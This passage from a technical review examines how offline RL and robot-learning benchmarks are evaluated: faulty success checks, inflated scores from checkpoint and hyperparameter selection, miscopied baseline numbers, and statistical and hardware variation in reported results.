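The first model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 the check's result matched the model's prediction. The second model rejected about two thirds of these, often because the situation could arise only if the program placed an object somewhere by force. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 errors in 49 tasks. Two people examined all 61 and agreed that each was an error. They also looked at 50 of the rejected cases and found no real errors. This supports the 61 but doesn't show how many errors the first model missed, so the true number could be higher.

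Forty of the errors are false successes. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to shake a bottle, but the check returns success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table. In another, the robot has to put a mouse on a stand, but it can succeed while holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand, because the check only tests whether the program has sent the command to open the gripper, and the rollout ends before the fingers have moved. The other 21 errors are false failures. In one RoboDojo task, the check rejects a figure 8 that the robot has placed upside down, although an 8 looks the same either way up and the instruction doesn't mention its orientation.

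Song and colleagues then corrected the checks and added a requirement that success last one second. They applied the original and corrected checks to the same rollouts from published policies.

| Benchmark | False successes | False failures | Tasks re-scored | Change in policies' success rates, in points | Largest share of one policy's rollouts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | All 50 | −2.7 to −3.9 | 5.6% |
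| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | 13 with known errors | 0 to −3.8 | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | 11 with known errors | +0.9 to +9.1 | 9.1% |

Re-scoring did not change the order of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, but on RoboDojo the gap between the top two, Rex-M1 and VPP, shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. With 11 tasks and ten starting layouts each, 0.9 points is a single rollout. The changes on RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo would be smaller across the full benchmarks, because Song and colleagues re-scored only tasks in which they had found an error.

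Results on individual tasks are much less stable than the averages. In RoboTwin's bell task, the original check counts a press when the gripper is still above the bell, because the simulator can report contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. With the corrected check, the X-VLA policy dropped from 95% to 20%, while the LingBot-VA policy kept all its successes. In the task of placing a stapler on a mat, the original check required a precise angle that was not in the instruction. With the corrected check, a third policy, Evo-1, went from no successes to succeeding in most rollouts.

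Neither this audit nor an earlier manual one covered Robomimic or D4RL, so the error rates above can't be applied to Robomimic's checks. Song and colleagues report that the manual audit found 22 bugs in RoboTwin, RoboCasa, VLABench, and LIBERO and its variants. Robomimic's Lift, Can and Square tasks each test for one simple physical outcome, which leaves less room for a mismatch between the task and its check than an instruction with several conditions. But someone still had to decide how high counts as "lifted", and a rollout that ends at the first success doesn't show whether the object stayed in place. An error would also be harder to average out, because Robomimic has only five simulated tasks and papers usually report each one separately.

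## Choosing what to report by testing in the simulator

A training run produces dozens of checkpoints, and researchers usually choose which one to report by running the candidates in the simulator. They choose hyperparameters the same way. Training is still offline because these rollouts don't change the policy's weights, but the selection relies on online interaction with the environment.

### The best of 40 checkpoints

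Mandlekar and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 epochs (fixed blocks of training steps), tested each of a run's 40 checkpoints with 50 rollouts, and reported the best one. On a physical arm, those 2,000 rollouts of up to 20 seconds each would take up to 11 hours for a single training run, not counting the time someone spends putting the objects back.

This rule inflates the score even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose each has a true success rate of 70%. A test of 50 rollouts then gives 35 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a measured rate of 64% or 76% is not unusual. The highest of 40 independent measurements averages 41.7 successes, or about 83%, so the reported score is about 13 points too high on average.

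Averaging over three seeds doesn't remove the error, because each seed contributes its own maximum, which is near 83 in this example. Taking the maximum also makes the result look more precise than it is, since the maxima would have a standard deviation of less than 3 points between seeds, compared with 6.5 for a single test. The Robomimic results for proficient Square show a similar pattern, with BC-RNN's best checkpoints scoring 84.0 ± 0.0 and its last checkpoints 74.0 ± 7.5.

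The size of the inflation depends on the true success rate. If 40 checkpoints all succeed 5% of the time, the reported score would be about 13%, and if they all succeed 95% of the time, it would be almost exactly 100%. So the scores of 100.0 on Lift and Can don't show that those policies never fail.

The example leaves out real differences in quality between checkpoints. When these exist, picking the highest score finds a better policy as well as a luckier one. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new rollouts would separate the two, because only the real advantage would persist. Robomimic's published scores are the maxima from the first test. Fujimoto and Gu average the last ten evaluations of each run, which avoids the bias from picking the maximum.

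### Choosing a checkpoint without the simulator

Without a simulator, the simplest choice is the last checkpoint. The usual choice in supervised learning is the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, meaning its predictions best fit demonstrations held back from training. Mandlekar and colleagues held back 10% of the demonstrations and compared both choices with the best-performing checkpoint.

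| Proficient-human data | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, exact positions, BC | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, exact positions, BC-RNN | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport, exact positions, BC | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Transport, exact positions, BC-RNN | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Square, images, BC | 20.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| Square, images, BC-RNN | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
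| Transport, images, BC | 16.0 | 38.7 | 55.3 |
| Transport, images, BC-RNN | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

Validation loss is a very poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, even with more validation data. When Mandlekar and colleagues held back 30% of the demonstrations for validation and trained BC-RNN on the rest, the best checkpoint on Square had a success rate of 80.7%, while the one with the lowest validation loss had a success rate of 2.7%. On Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

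The loss was usually lowest early, between epochs 100 and 300, while the success rate kept rising long afterwards, often together with the loss. Part of the reason may be that the loss depends on the learned widths of the bell curves in a policy's output, and a narrow curve that is slightly off target incurs a large loss. Mandlekar and colleagues replaced these widths with a tiny fixed one in the rollouts, so a policy that was too confident about its actions was not penalized there.

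The last checkpoint does far better. Mandlekar and colleagues call it significantly worse than the best one, but much of the gap of 6 to 17 points could be luck in the best checkpoint's score. If forty checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70%, the highest test score would still be 13 points above the average.

### Tuning the settings

Researchers search over hyperparameters as well as checkpoints, and a poor hyperparameter setting can lower the success rate more than a poor checkpoint. The original BCQ includes a small network that adjusts each suggested action. Switching this network on lowered BCQ's success rate on proficient data from 88.7% to 8.0% on Can and from 50.0% to 3.3% on Square, though it usually helped on machine-generated data. For CQL, a learning rate ten times smaller cut the success rate on proficient Lift data from 92.7% to 21.3%.

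BC-RNN is less fragile, but how much a setting matters depends on the task. Shrinking its memory from 400 units to 100 lowered the score from 84.0 to 81.3 on proficient Square and from 71.3 to 47.3 on proficient Transport. Testing on Square alone would have made the smaller network look nearly as good as the larger one.

Mandlekar and colleagues chose separate settings for each of the three data sources. For both kinds of human data, they tuned mostly on Square and Transport, so their scores on those two tasks come from the same simulated tasks they used to choose the settings. They left Tool Hang untuned to see whether the settings would carry over to a harder task, and BC-RNN's settings carried over far better with images than with exact positions. The Tool Hang scores still depend on testing in the simulator because, like the other scores, they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

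### D4RL's tuning tasks and the online evaluation budget

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, describe D4RL's split between tuning tasks and test tasks as an online evaluation budget of one, because a researcher who follows it tests only one policy on the test task. A company is in a similar position if it can tune its methods on similar machines in a simulator but can try only one policy on the real machine.

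Later papers mostly didn't follow the split. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that researchers still tended to compare new methods using each one's best settings, often without saying how many they had tried. Two years later, *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reported the same of most offline RL papers. ReBRAC, for example, uses different settings for different D4RL datasets. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025), Jackson, Berdica and colleagues object that this amounts to proposing a different method for each task.

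Kurenkov and Kolesnikov wanted papers to report a score for every budget instead of one score for an unstated budget. Their budget $B$ is the number of trained policies that a researcher tests before keeping the best. A researcher draws $N$ combinations of settings at random, trains a policy with each, and tests all of them once. From the $N$ results, it's then possible to calculate what someone with a smaller budget could expect. If the results in ascending order are $V_1, \dots, V_N$, the expected best of $B$ randomly chosen policies is

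$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^B-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^B\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the best of the $B$ draws is policy $i$. Take three policies with returns of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. With a budget of one, the expected return is their average, 2,000. With a budget of two, the formula allows the same policy to be drawn twice, so the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the expected return is 2,444. Once a search has been run, reporting the whole curve requires no further training or testing.

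They applied this to published results from NeoRL, another offline RL benchmark. The table gives expected raw returns on its version of Hopper.

| Method | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 3 | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1325 | 1605 | 1742 | 1826 | 1986 | – |

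Someone who could test only one policy would do about equally well with CQL or BC, and someone who could test two or three would do better with BC. A conventional results table would give 2832 for CQL and 2179 for BC, making CQL look 30% better, but that advantage depends on being able to try many settings and keep the best. The comparison is a little unfair to BC, which was tried with only three settings and might have scored higher with 30.

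Kurenkov and Kolesnikov removed that imbalance by giving BC, CQL and TD3+BC equal search budgets in simulators of energy management, stock trading and industrial control. BC was again competitive when budgets were small. None of these data come from D4RL or Robomimic, so CQL may overtake BC at a different budget on those benchmarks.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's measure has two drawbacks. It assumes that testing a policy gives its true quality (they averaged 100 rollouts), whereas a user may be able to run only a few. It also counts only the best policy found, but failures along the way matter too if each test lets a half-working policy drive a car. They accept that the measure is of limited use in such cases.

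### The Clean Slate protocol

Jackson and colleagues dealt with the first of these drawbacks by counting individual rollouts. They begin by distinguishing four settings that papers had all been calling offline RL:

- **Zero-shot:** train one policy and deploy it without any testing or later changes.
- **Selection before deployment:** train several policies, test them with a limited number of rollouts, and deploy the best.
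- **Selection after deployment:** train several policies, deploy one, and switch between them depending on how they perform in use.
- **Offline-to-online:** train one policy offline and continue training it on data gathered after deployment.

They argue that many papers implicitly use selection before deployment, but with an unlimited and unreported number of rollouts. Their protocol measures performance in this setting at each number of rollouts. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its hyperparameters, which must be the same for every dataset.

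The evaluation then runs as follows:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's range and train 20 policies.
2. Run each policy for a large number of rollouts and store every return.
3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random and simulate a user who has to choose among them. Each test reveals the return of one rollout, drawn from the stored returns.
4. After each test, note which policy the user would now choose, and record that policy's true average return.
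5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times and average the results.

The simulated user follows a standard rule for bandit problems, in which someone has to find the best of several options from noisy trials. The user next tests the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average so far plus a margin that shrinks the more that policy is tested. The protocol differs most from Robomimic's in step 4. A lucky rollout can still lead the user to choose a bad policy, but the recorded score is that policy's true average, so the luck doesn't inflate it.

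Jackson and colleagues applied the protocol to ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. Three are locomotion datasets (hopper-medium, halfcheetah-medium-expert and walker2d-medium-replay). Another three are the human, cloned and expert datasets for Adroit's pen task, which they chose because algorithms often get either zero or a perfect score on the other Adroit tasks. The last three are kitchen-mixed, maze2d-large and antmaze-large-diverse.

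No algorithm did well on everything. ReBRAC had the top score at some number of rollouts on five of the nine datasets, and IQL did on four. This is a generous standard, since a method can meet it by leading over only a small range of rollouts. Jackson and colleagues recommend these two algorithms as the baselines for future work.

On the six datasets outside locomotion, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked higher than sixth of the ten and never beat BC, whatever the number of rollouts. The papers that introduced these methods had tested them only on locomotion tasks. Their code also includes the simulator's true rule for when a rollout ends, such as when the robot falls over, which the recordings don't contain. Jackson and colleagues kept the rule for comparability, but call access to it an unrealistic assumption.

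They then built two new methods from parts of the old ones. TD3-AWR is ReBRAC with IQL's cloning penalty, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the critic rates highly. It beat ReBRAC at every number of rollouts on six of the nine datasets, and IQL on seven. MoBRAC, which trains ReBRAC on transitions generated by MOPO's model, beat the older model-based methods on six. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the ideas for both methods came from results on the same nine datasets.

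A similar problem affects the protocol as a whole. The hyperparameter ranges come from the algorithms' original papers, and researchers had often chosen them by testing on D4RL. The count of rollouts does not include that earlier testing.

### Distractor policies

Some of Jackson and colleagues' curves dip as the number of rollouts grows, even though more testing should lead to better choices. They traced the dip to a group of ReBRAC policies trained on hopper-medium, which they call distractor policies. These policies were worse on average than the most consistent ones but occasionally had a higher return.

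In an invented example, five policies score 95 in every rollout, while three distractors score 105 in a third of their rollouts and 40 in the rest, for an average of about 62. A user who tests one policy at random and keeps it has a 38% chance of holding a distractor. A user who tests all eight once and keeps the highest scorer will choose a distractor if any of the three scores 105, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. The second user does eight times as much testing, but the expected true score of the chosen policy is 71.5, compared with 82.5 for the first user.

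Further tests of the same policies would expose the distractors. Adding more policies makes the problem worse because each one is another chance of a misleadingly good first result. In Jackson and colleagues' experiments, the dip grew with the number of candidates, and they conclude that someone who can run only a few rollouts should also limit the number of policies to choose from. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's measure can't capture this effect because it is calculated as if each test were accurate.

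### Choosing from the logs

All of this still requires rollouts. The alternative is to choose from logged data alone. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) confirmed that offline RL algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters, but found that with the right algorithm and value estimation method, they could reliably rank the trained policies and pick one close to the best.

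The method at the centre of the debate that followed is fitted Q evaluation. It takes a finished policy $\pi$ and trains a new critic on the logged data towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Each policy is then ranked by the return its critic predicts from recorded starting states. The critic's training target has no maximum over actions, so it doesn't favor overestimated ones, but the critic must still extrapolate whenever the policy chooses an unrecorded action.

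The critic is also a neural network, with its own size, learning rate and other settings. Paine and colleagues acknowledged that choosing these settings remained a challenge, and *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) started from that problem. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) adds that there is no apparent reason to expect choosing the critic's settings to be easier than the original selection problem, and offers four ways to do it.

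Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several selection methods on their non-robotic tasks, and none was consistently best. Ranking policies by how closely their actions match the recorded ones often did reasonably well. However, this favours policies that resemble the behaviour policy, so it gives up some of the improvement that offline RL is meant to provide. With small budgets, choosing at random was competitive with the other methods and sometimes the best.

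### Choosing robot policies without rollouts

In imitation learning there may be no rewards to train a critic, so most of the effort has gone into finding a better measure than validation loss. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) identifies two reasons why validation loss fails. The loss penalises every deviation from the demonstration, including small ones from which the policy would easily recover. It also gives full weight to the rest of the demonstration after an error that would have ended the attempt.

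RACE scores a checkpoint on successful trajectories held out from its training. At each step, it looks up similar situations in those trajectories and measures how much the recorded actions differ. This gives a threshold, which is loose when the arm moves through free space and tight when it places something precisely. A predicted action within the threshold scores 1, and one that deviates by twice the threshold scores about 0.37. RACE multiplies these scores together along the trajectory and rates the checkpoint by the average of the running product.

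Suppose a policy scores 1 at nine of ten steps and 0.5 at the other. The plain average is 0.95 wherever the lower score occurs. If it occurs at the third step, the running product is 1 for two steps and 0.5 for the remaining eight, so the rating is 0.6. If it occurs at the ninth, the rating is 0.9.

Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated two-handed tasks with 12 checkpoints per training run, measuring each checkpoint's true success rate with 200 rollouts. The rank correlation between rating and success, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.83 for RACE and 0.52 for validation loss. RACE's top choice was the best checkpoint in 44% of runs, compared with 31% for validation loss. Validation loss's correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.93, so RACE's advantage on ordinary held-out demonstrations is likely but not certain. The advantage was much clearer when the reference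 trajectories came from another policy's successful rollouts, where the correlation was 0.79 for RACE and −0.10 for validation loss.

The evaluation also included 1,800 rollouts on a physical arm, covering six tasks with ten checkpoints each. For a Diffusion Policy, validation loss ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse order of their success rates, while RACE's ranking agreed with those rates. For π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, validation loss was moderately informative and RACE was more so.

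The objection to fitted Q evaluation also applies to RACE, because it has settings too, and Kim and colleagues used different ones for different tasks. With the same settings everywhere, its average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69, still well above the 0.48 of the next-best criterion they tried. They present RACE as a way to shortlist checkpoints, because it ranks them without estimating their success rates and can't be used to determine whether a policy would recover from a mistake in a situation absent from the recordings.

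*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports a failure that no score on recorded demonstrations is likely to reveal. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm dropping a ball into a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real rollouts. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot. The kind with the lowest error, Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all dataset sizes.

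The arm never left its resting position in 96% of the policy's rollouts. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator moved, and a policy that keeps the arm still predicts those frames perfectly. The operator always moved eventually, so the held-out data contain no example of an arm that never moves. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, while the validation figures got slightly worse.

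Error also didn't reflect differences between seeds in how often the arm started moving. Four training runs of SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model, used the same 200 demonstrations and had errors within about 1% of each other, but on the robot the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts. Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm did move, however, lower error was associated with higher success, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

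Cowling's training curves also resemble Robomimic's. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell, by as much as 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each run a tenth of the way through. Cowling therefore recommends using action error rather than loss to decide when to stop training, and tests on the robot to choose between seeds or kinds of policy. He ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so his evidence for the stopping rule is incomplete, and all of it comes from one task on one arm.

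## Comparing methods across papers

Most papers on these benchmarks present their results in a table with a row for each dataset and a column for each method. Researchers usually train their own method, perhaps rerun the closest competitors, and copy the remaining numbers from earlier papers. Copying saves a lot of computation and is arguably fairer, since researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method well. But a copied number depends on the earlier paper's dataset version, rule for choosing checkpoints, and tuning, which are seldom listed in the new table.

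### A table with both kinds of number

*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes it unusually easy to see which scores were copied from earlier papers. Its method, SAGE, builds on DV, a planner that generates many possible futures and uses a critic to pick the most promising, and adds a check on whether the first few steps of each plan are physically plausible. The main D4RL table compares SAGE with 11 older methods. An asterisk marks the four that the authors reran, and the scores for the other seven, including BC, BCQ, CQL and IQL, come from the literature.

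The paper's own locomotion runs use v2 of the datasets, but its BC and CQL scores match those in the 2020 D4RL paper, which predates v2. Kostrikov and colleagues had published v2 scores for both methods in 2021.

| Dataset | BC, as copied | BC on v2 | CQL, as copied | CQL on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 35.8 | 55.2 | 62.4 | 91.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 11.3 | 18.1 | 48.6 | 95.0 |
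| walker2d-medium-replay | 11.8 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| Average of nine locomotion datasets | 31.9 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 77.6 |

Some of the difference may come from the code, since Kostrikov and colleagues used a newer implementation of CQL. Whatever its cause, the difference changes how CQL compares with other methods. Diffuser, an early diffusion planner that Lu, Han and colleagues did rerun, averages 77.5 and appears to beat CQL by almost 14 points, but it is level with CQL's v2 average of 77.6. IQL's scores in the table, unlike CQL's, come from v2, and they put IQL 13 points ahead of CQL. When Kostrikov and colleagues used v2 for every method, CQL was slightly ahead of IQL (77.6 against 76.9).

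No simple correction would fix this, because BC's score on hopper-medium-expert moved in the opposite direction, falling from 111.9 in the D4RL paper to 52.5 on v2. The copied numbers also include the CQL scores for Hopper and Walker2d that disagree with the D4RL paper's own raw returns, so those probable errors were still being repeated six years later.

Copying can also introduce new errors. In the AntMaze rows, CQL's four scores are in the order of Kostrikov and colleagues' table, which starts with the medium maze, but the row labels start with the large one. CQL therefore appears to beat IQL on antmaze-large-diverse, 61.2 to 47.5, when its actual score there was 14.9. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025), which shares two authors with the SAGE paper, has the same error. Recomputing the averages would not reveal it, because reordering the scores leaves the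 AntMaze average unchanged. Recomputing does reveal a different error for LDCQ, another copied method, whose nine locomotion scores average 76.4, not the printed 81.6.

None of this affects SAGE's main claim, because Lu, Han and colleagues ran SAGE and DV with the same trained planner and critic. SAGE averaged 84.4 on locomotion, against DV's 82.9. SAGE also has the highest average in the main text's locomotion table, but that table includes only planners. The full table in the appendix adds DQL, a diffusion-based method that doesn't plan ahead, which averaged 89.1 when rerun on the same nine datasets.

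### How far luck can move a score

Even if the authors rerun everything, two methods can differ by chance. A success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 50 rollouts and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} = 0.057$, so the interval is 80% give or take 11 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two such policies is larger still, at about 16 points either way. Many published improvements on Robomimic are smaller than that. Narrowing the interval for one policy to two points either way would take more than 1,500 rollouts.

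This calculation covers only random variation between test episodes, such as where the nut starts. Training the same method with another seed gives a different policy, which may perform better or worse, and running more rollouts of the first policy doesn't measure that difference. Lu, Han and colleagues tested each method for 500 episodes per task and estimated SAGE's average advantage over DV at 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.8. They computed that interval by resampling episodes, so it doesn't account for variation from retraining the planner or the two networks that SAGE adds to it.

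The "±" in a table can also mean different things. Fujimoto and Gu report the standard deviation between seeds; Lu, Han and colleagues report the standard error over episodes; and Omi and colleagues, in the JumpStart study, report half the width of a 95% interval. If five seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same average could be reported with ±10, ±4.5 (its standard error) or about ±12 (half the width of its 95% interval).

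BC-RNN's score of 84.0 ± 0.0 on Robomimic's proficient Square data means only that the best checkpoint of each of the three runs succeeded in 42 of its 50 rollouts. Success rates from 50 rollouts move in steps of two points, so exact ties can happen by chance. If all 40 checkpoints in each run had a true success rate of 70%, the three runs would have the same maximum about one time in 20. Mandlekar and colleagues' tables contain dozens of such averages, so a few should show ± 0.0. Even without the bias from picking the best checkpoint, 126 successes in 150 rollouts would leave an uncertainty of about six points either way.

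### Averages over many tasks

Researchers usually sum up a method with one average over all tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how unreliable such a number can be. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate a typical paper with three to 20 runs. The median score across games, the usual summary for these games, varied so much between samples that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Reliable comparisons of medians took 50 to 100 runs, far more than most groups can do.

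The choice of summary is part of the problem. One very high score can dominate a mean, as AlgaeDICE's result on D4RL's merge road did. A median has the opposite fault, since a method could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend two other measures:

- The **interquartile mean** (IQM) pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest.
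- The **optimality gap** is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, such as 100. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero.

Suppose a method has two runs on each of four tasks, with scores of 0 and 0, 40 and 50, 90 and 94, and 190 and 200. The mean is 83. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages 40, 50, 90 and 94 to give 68.5. The shortfalls from 100 are 100, 100, 60, 50, 10, 6, 0 and 0, so the optimality gap, which is their mean, is 40.8. If the last task's scores doubled, the mean would rise to almost 132 and the other two measures would stay the same. If the first task's scores rose from 0 to 30, the IQM would stay the same but the optimality gap would shrink to 33.3. It's useful to report the optimality gap with the IQM because the IQM leaves out the complete failures.

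To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap. For each task, they randomly draw the original number of runs with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once. They then recalculate the IQM from the redrawn scores and repeat this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. In the example, one redraw might use 40 twice on the second task and leave the third task as it was, for an IQM of 66. Over all possible redraws, the interval runs from 65 to 72.

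Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs per task, because three runs rarely show the full range of results that training can produce. The bootstrap also keeps the set of tasks fixed, so the interval from 65 to 72 applies only to these four tasks. The method might do much better or worse on four others.

### The same policy on another graphics card

A trained policy can also score differently on different graphics cards. In *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA*, Dao, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on two newer manipulation benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-GR1. Their policies start each action from random noise, and the simulator renders slightly different images on different models of graphics card. A small difference in one pixel can change an action and the rest of the rollout. They therefore tested each policy four times,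 using two test seeds on each of two cards (an A100 and an RTX 5090).

On LIBERO, the results varied by about 1 to 1.5 points. On RoboCasa-GR1, Dao and colleagues report that the same checkpoint's score can change by several points when it is run on a different graphics card.

| RoboCasa-GR1, success rate (%) | Mean of four tests | One test on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy, ordinary training | 48.2 | 50.3 |
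| Small policy, with their method | 50.5 | 52.8 |

The new method gains 2.3 points over the baseline in one column and 2.5 in the other. But if a later paper copied the baseline from one column and the new method from the other, it would report a gain of either 0.2 or 4.6 points.

Four tests are too few to show how much of this is due to the card and how much to chance. Each test has 480 rollouts, and chance alone would give repeated tests a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, about as much as Dao and colleagues observed. Either way, the practical advice is to test both methods more than once on the same machine. Robomimic policies that use camera images also depend on rendered pictures. Policies that read exact positions don't depend on rendering, but changes in the physics software can still affect them.

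### JumpStart: what changes when everyone gets tuned

Omi and colleagues ran all their experiments themselves rather than copying results from other papers. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. Half the datasets come from Minari and cover robot control and maze tasks with continuous actions. The other half are recordings of 57 Atari games, with 100,000 steps each.

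The ten algorithms are BC, BCQ, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC, Decision Transformer, Diffusion Policy, BCP, ACT and VQ-BeT. The last three all use imitation learning. BCP is BC trained only on the recorded trajectories with the highest returns, ACT uses a transformer to output a short chunk of actions, and VQ-BeT chooses from a learned vocabulary of typical actions. IQL, ReBRAC, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy ran only on the continuous tasks.

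For each pair of algorithm and dataset, the procedure was as follows:

1. Try about 200 combinations of hyperparameters from wide ranges. Some are random, and others come from a search method that favours settings similar to the best ones so far.
2. Train a policy with each combination for a fixed time, such as 500,000 steps for the methods with a critic on continuous tasks.
3. Test the last checkpoint of each policy for 100 rollouts.
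4. Average the scores of the best quarter of the policies, which gives one score for the pair.

Omi and colleagues checked whether the ranges were too narrow by looking for good settings clustered near the edges, and found little sign of this. They also trained one strong setting per pair with five new seeds, and the resulting ranking of the algorithms was almost the same as the one from the best quarter.

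**Tuning changed the order of methods.** Omi and colleagues ran the original code for BCQ, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC and Decision Transformer on 49 of the continuous datasets, using the recommended settings or those for the most similar dataset. With these settings, BCQ ranked above IQL. After tuning, scores rose substantially and IQL ranked above BCQ on both the IQM and the optimality gap. Part of the improvement reflects a poor fit between the recommended settings and Minari's new recordings, which they were not meant for. The same problem can affect any paper that runs a baseline with default settings on a new benchmark.

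Scores also varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairs. Running more seeds of a badly tuned baseline therefore measures its score more precisely but doesn't correct for the poor tuning. Most of the improvement on continuous tasks came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

Behavioral cloning (BC) did better after tuning than in earlier comparisons, which often ranked it near the bottom. BC and BCP placed around the middle on continuous tasks and took the top two places on Atari, where BCP had an IQM of 0.99 and BC had 0.95. On JumpStart's scale, 1 is the average return of the recordings. CQL followed at 0.91, while BCQ scored only 0.05. The Atari result is partly expected, because a well-trained agent made all the recordings and cloning works best on expert data.

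**The leader depended on the tasks.** ACT had the best overall score on continuous tasks, but it didn't lead everywhere.

| Collection | Datasets | BC | BCQ | ACT | Highest IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 6 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.88 | ACT |
| Adroit | 12 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | Decision Transformer (0.75) |
| FrankaKitchen | 3 | 1.74 | 0.16 | 2.13 | ACT |
| Point Maze | 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | BCQ |
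| Locomotion and other MuJoCo tasks | 28 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 | IQL |

The MuJoCo tasks make up almost half the datasets and hardly distinguish between these methods, while BCQ comes first in Point Maze but scores less than a tenth as much as ACT in the kitchen. Someone choosing which tasks to include can therefore influence which method wins. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random subsets of 10 to 20 datasets, about the size of a typical paper's benchmark. They found subsets of 10 or 12 datasets on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ came first on both measures. Even without deliberate selection, 25% of random subsets of 10 had a different winner from the full set on both measures, compared with 15% of subsets of 20 and about 10% of subsets of 25.

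The source of the data also mattered. Mandlekar and colleagues had already found that results on machine-generated data don't carry over to human data. Omi and colleagues sorted the continuous datasets into five groups by source: people, trained agents, scripted controllers, cloned policies, and agents combined with planners. They compared the groups' method rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The average between groups was about 0.17, which means that two groups' rankings put roughly 58% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance and about 63% for random groups of the same sizes. Rankings therefore also carry over poorly between different kinds of machine-generated data, although four of the groups have only four to eight datasets, and small groups give noisy rankings.

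**Good defaults partly transferred to new environments.** Few researchers can run 200 trials per dataset, so Omi and colleagues looked for better default settings. They took the best 10% of trials on each dataset, pooled them, and used the median value of each hyperparameter. They then tested these settings with six of the algorithms on 25 held-out environments.

| Settings | IQM | Optimality gap |
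|---|---|---|
| Defaults of d3rlpy, a widely used code library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Medians from other environments | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on the environment itself | 0.93 | 0.27 |

This is the study's most useful result for someone who has only logged data, because the middle row required no rollouts on the target task. The remaining gap is probably hard to close this way. On most continuous tasks, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation, but these differed between tasks.

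Omi and colleagues also trained a model to recommend three algorithms from a description of the dataset, such as its origin and the length of its episodes. For environments not in its training data, the best algorithm was among the three 63% of the time, compared with 47% for always recommending the three best algorithms overall.

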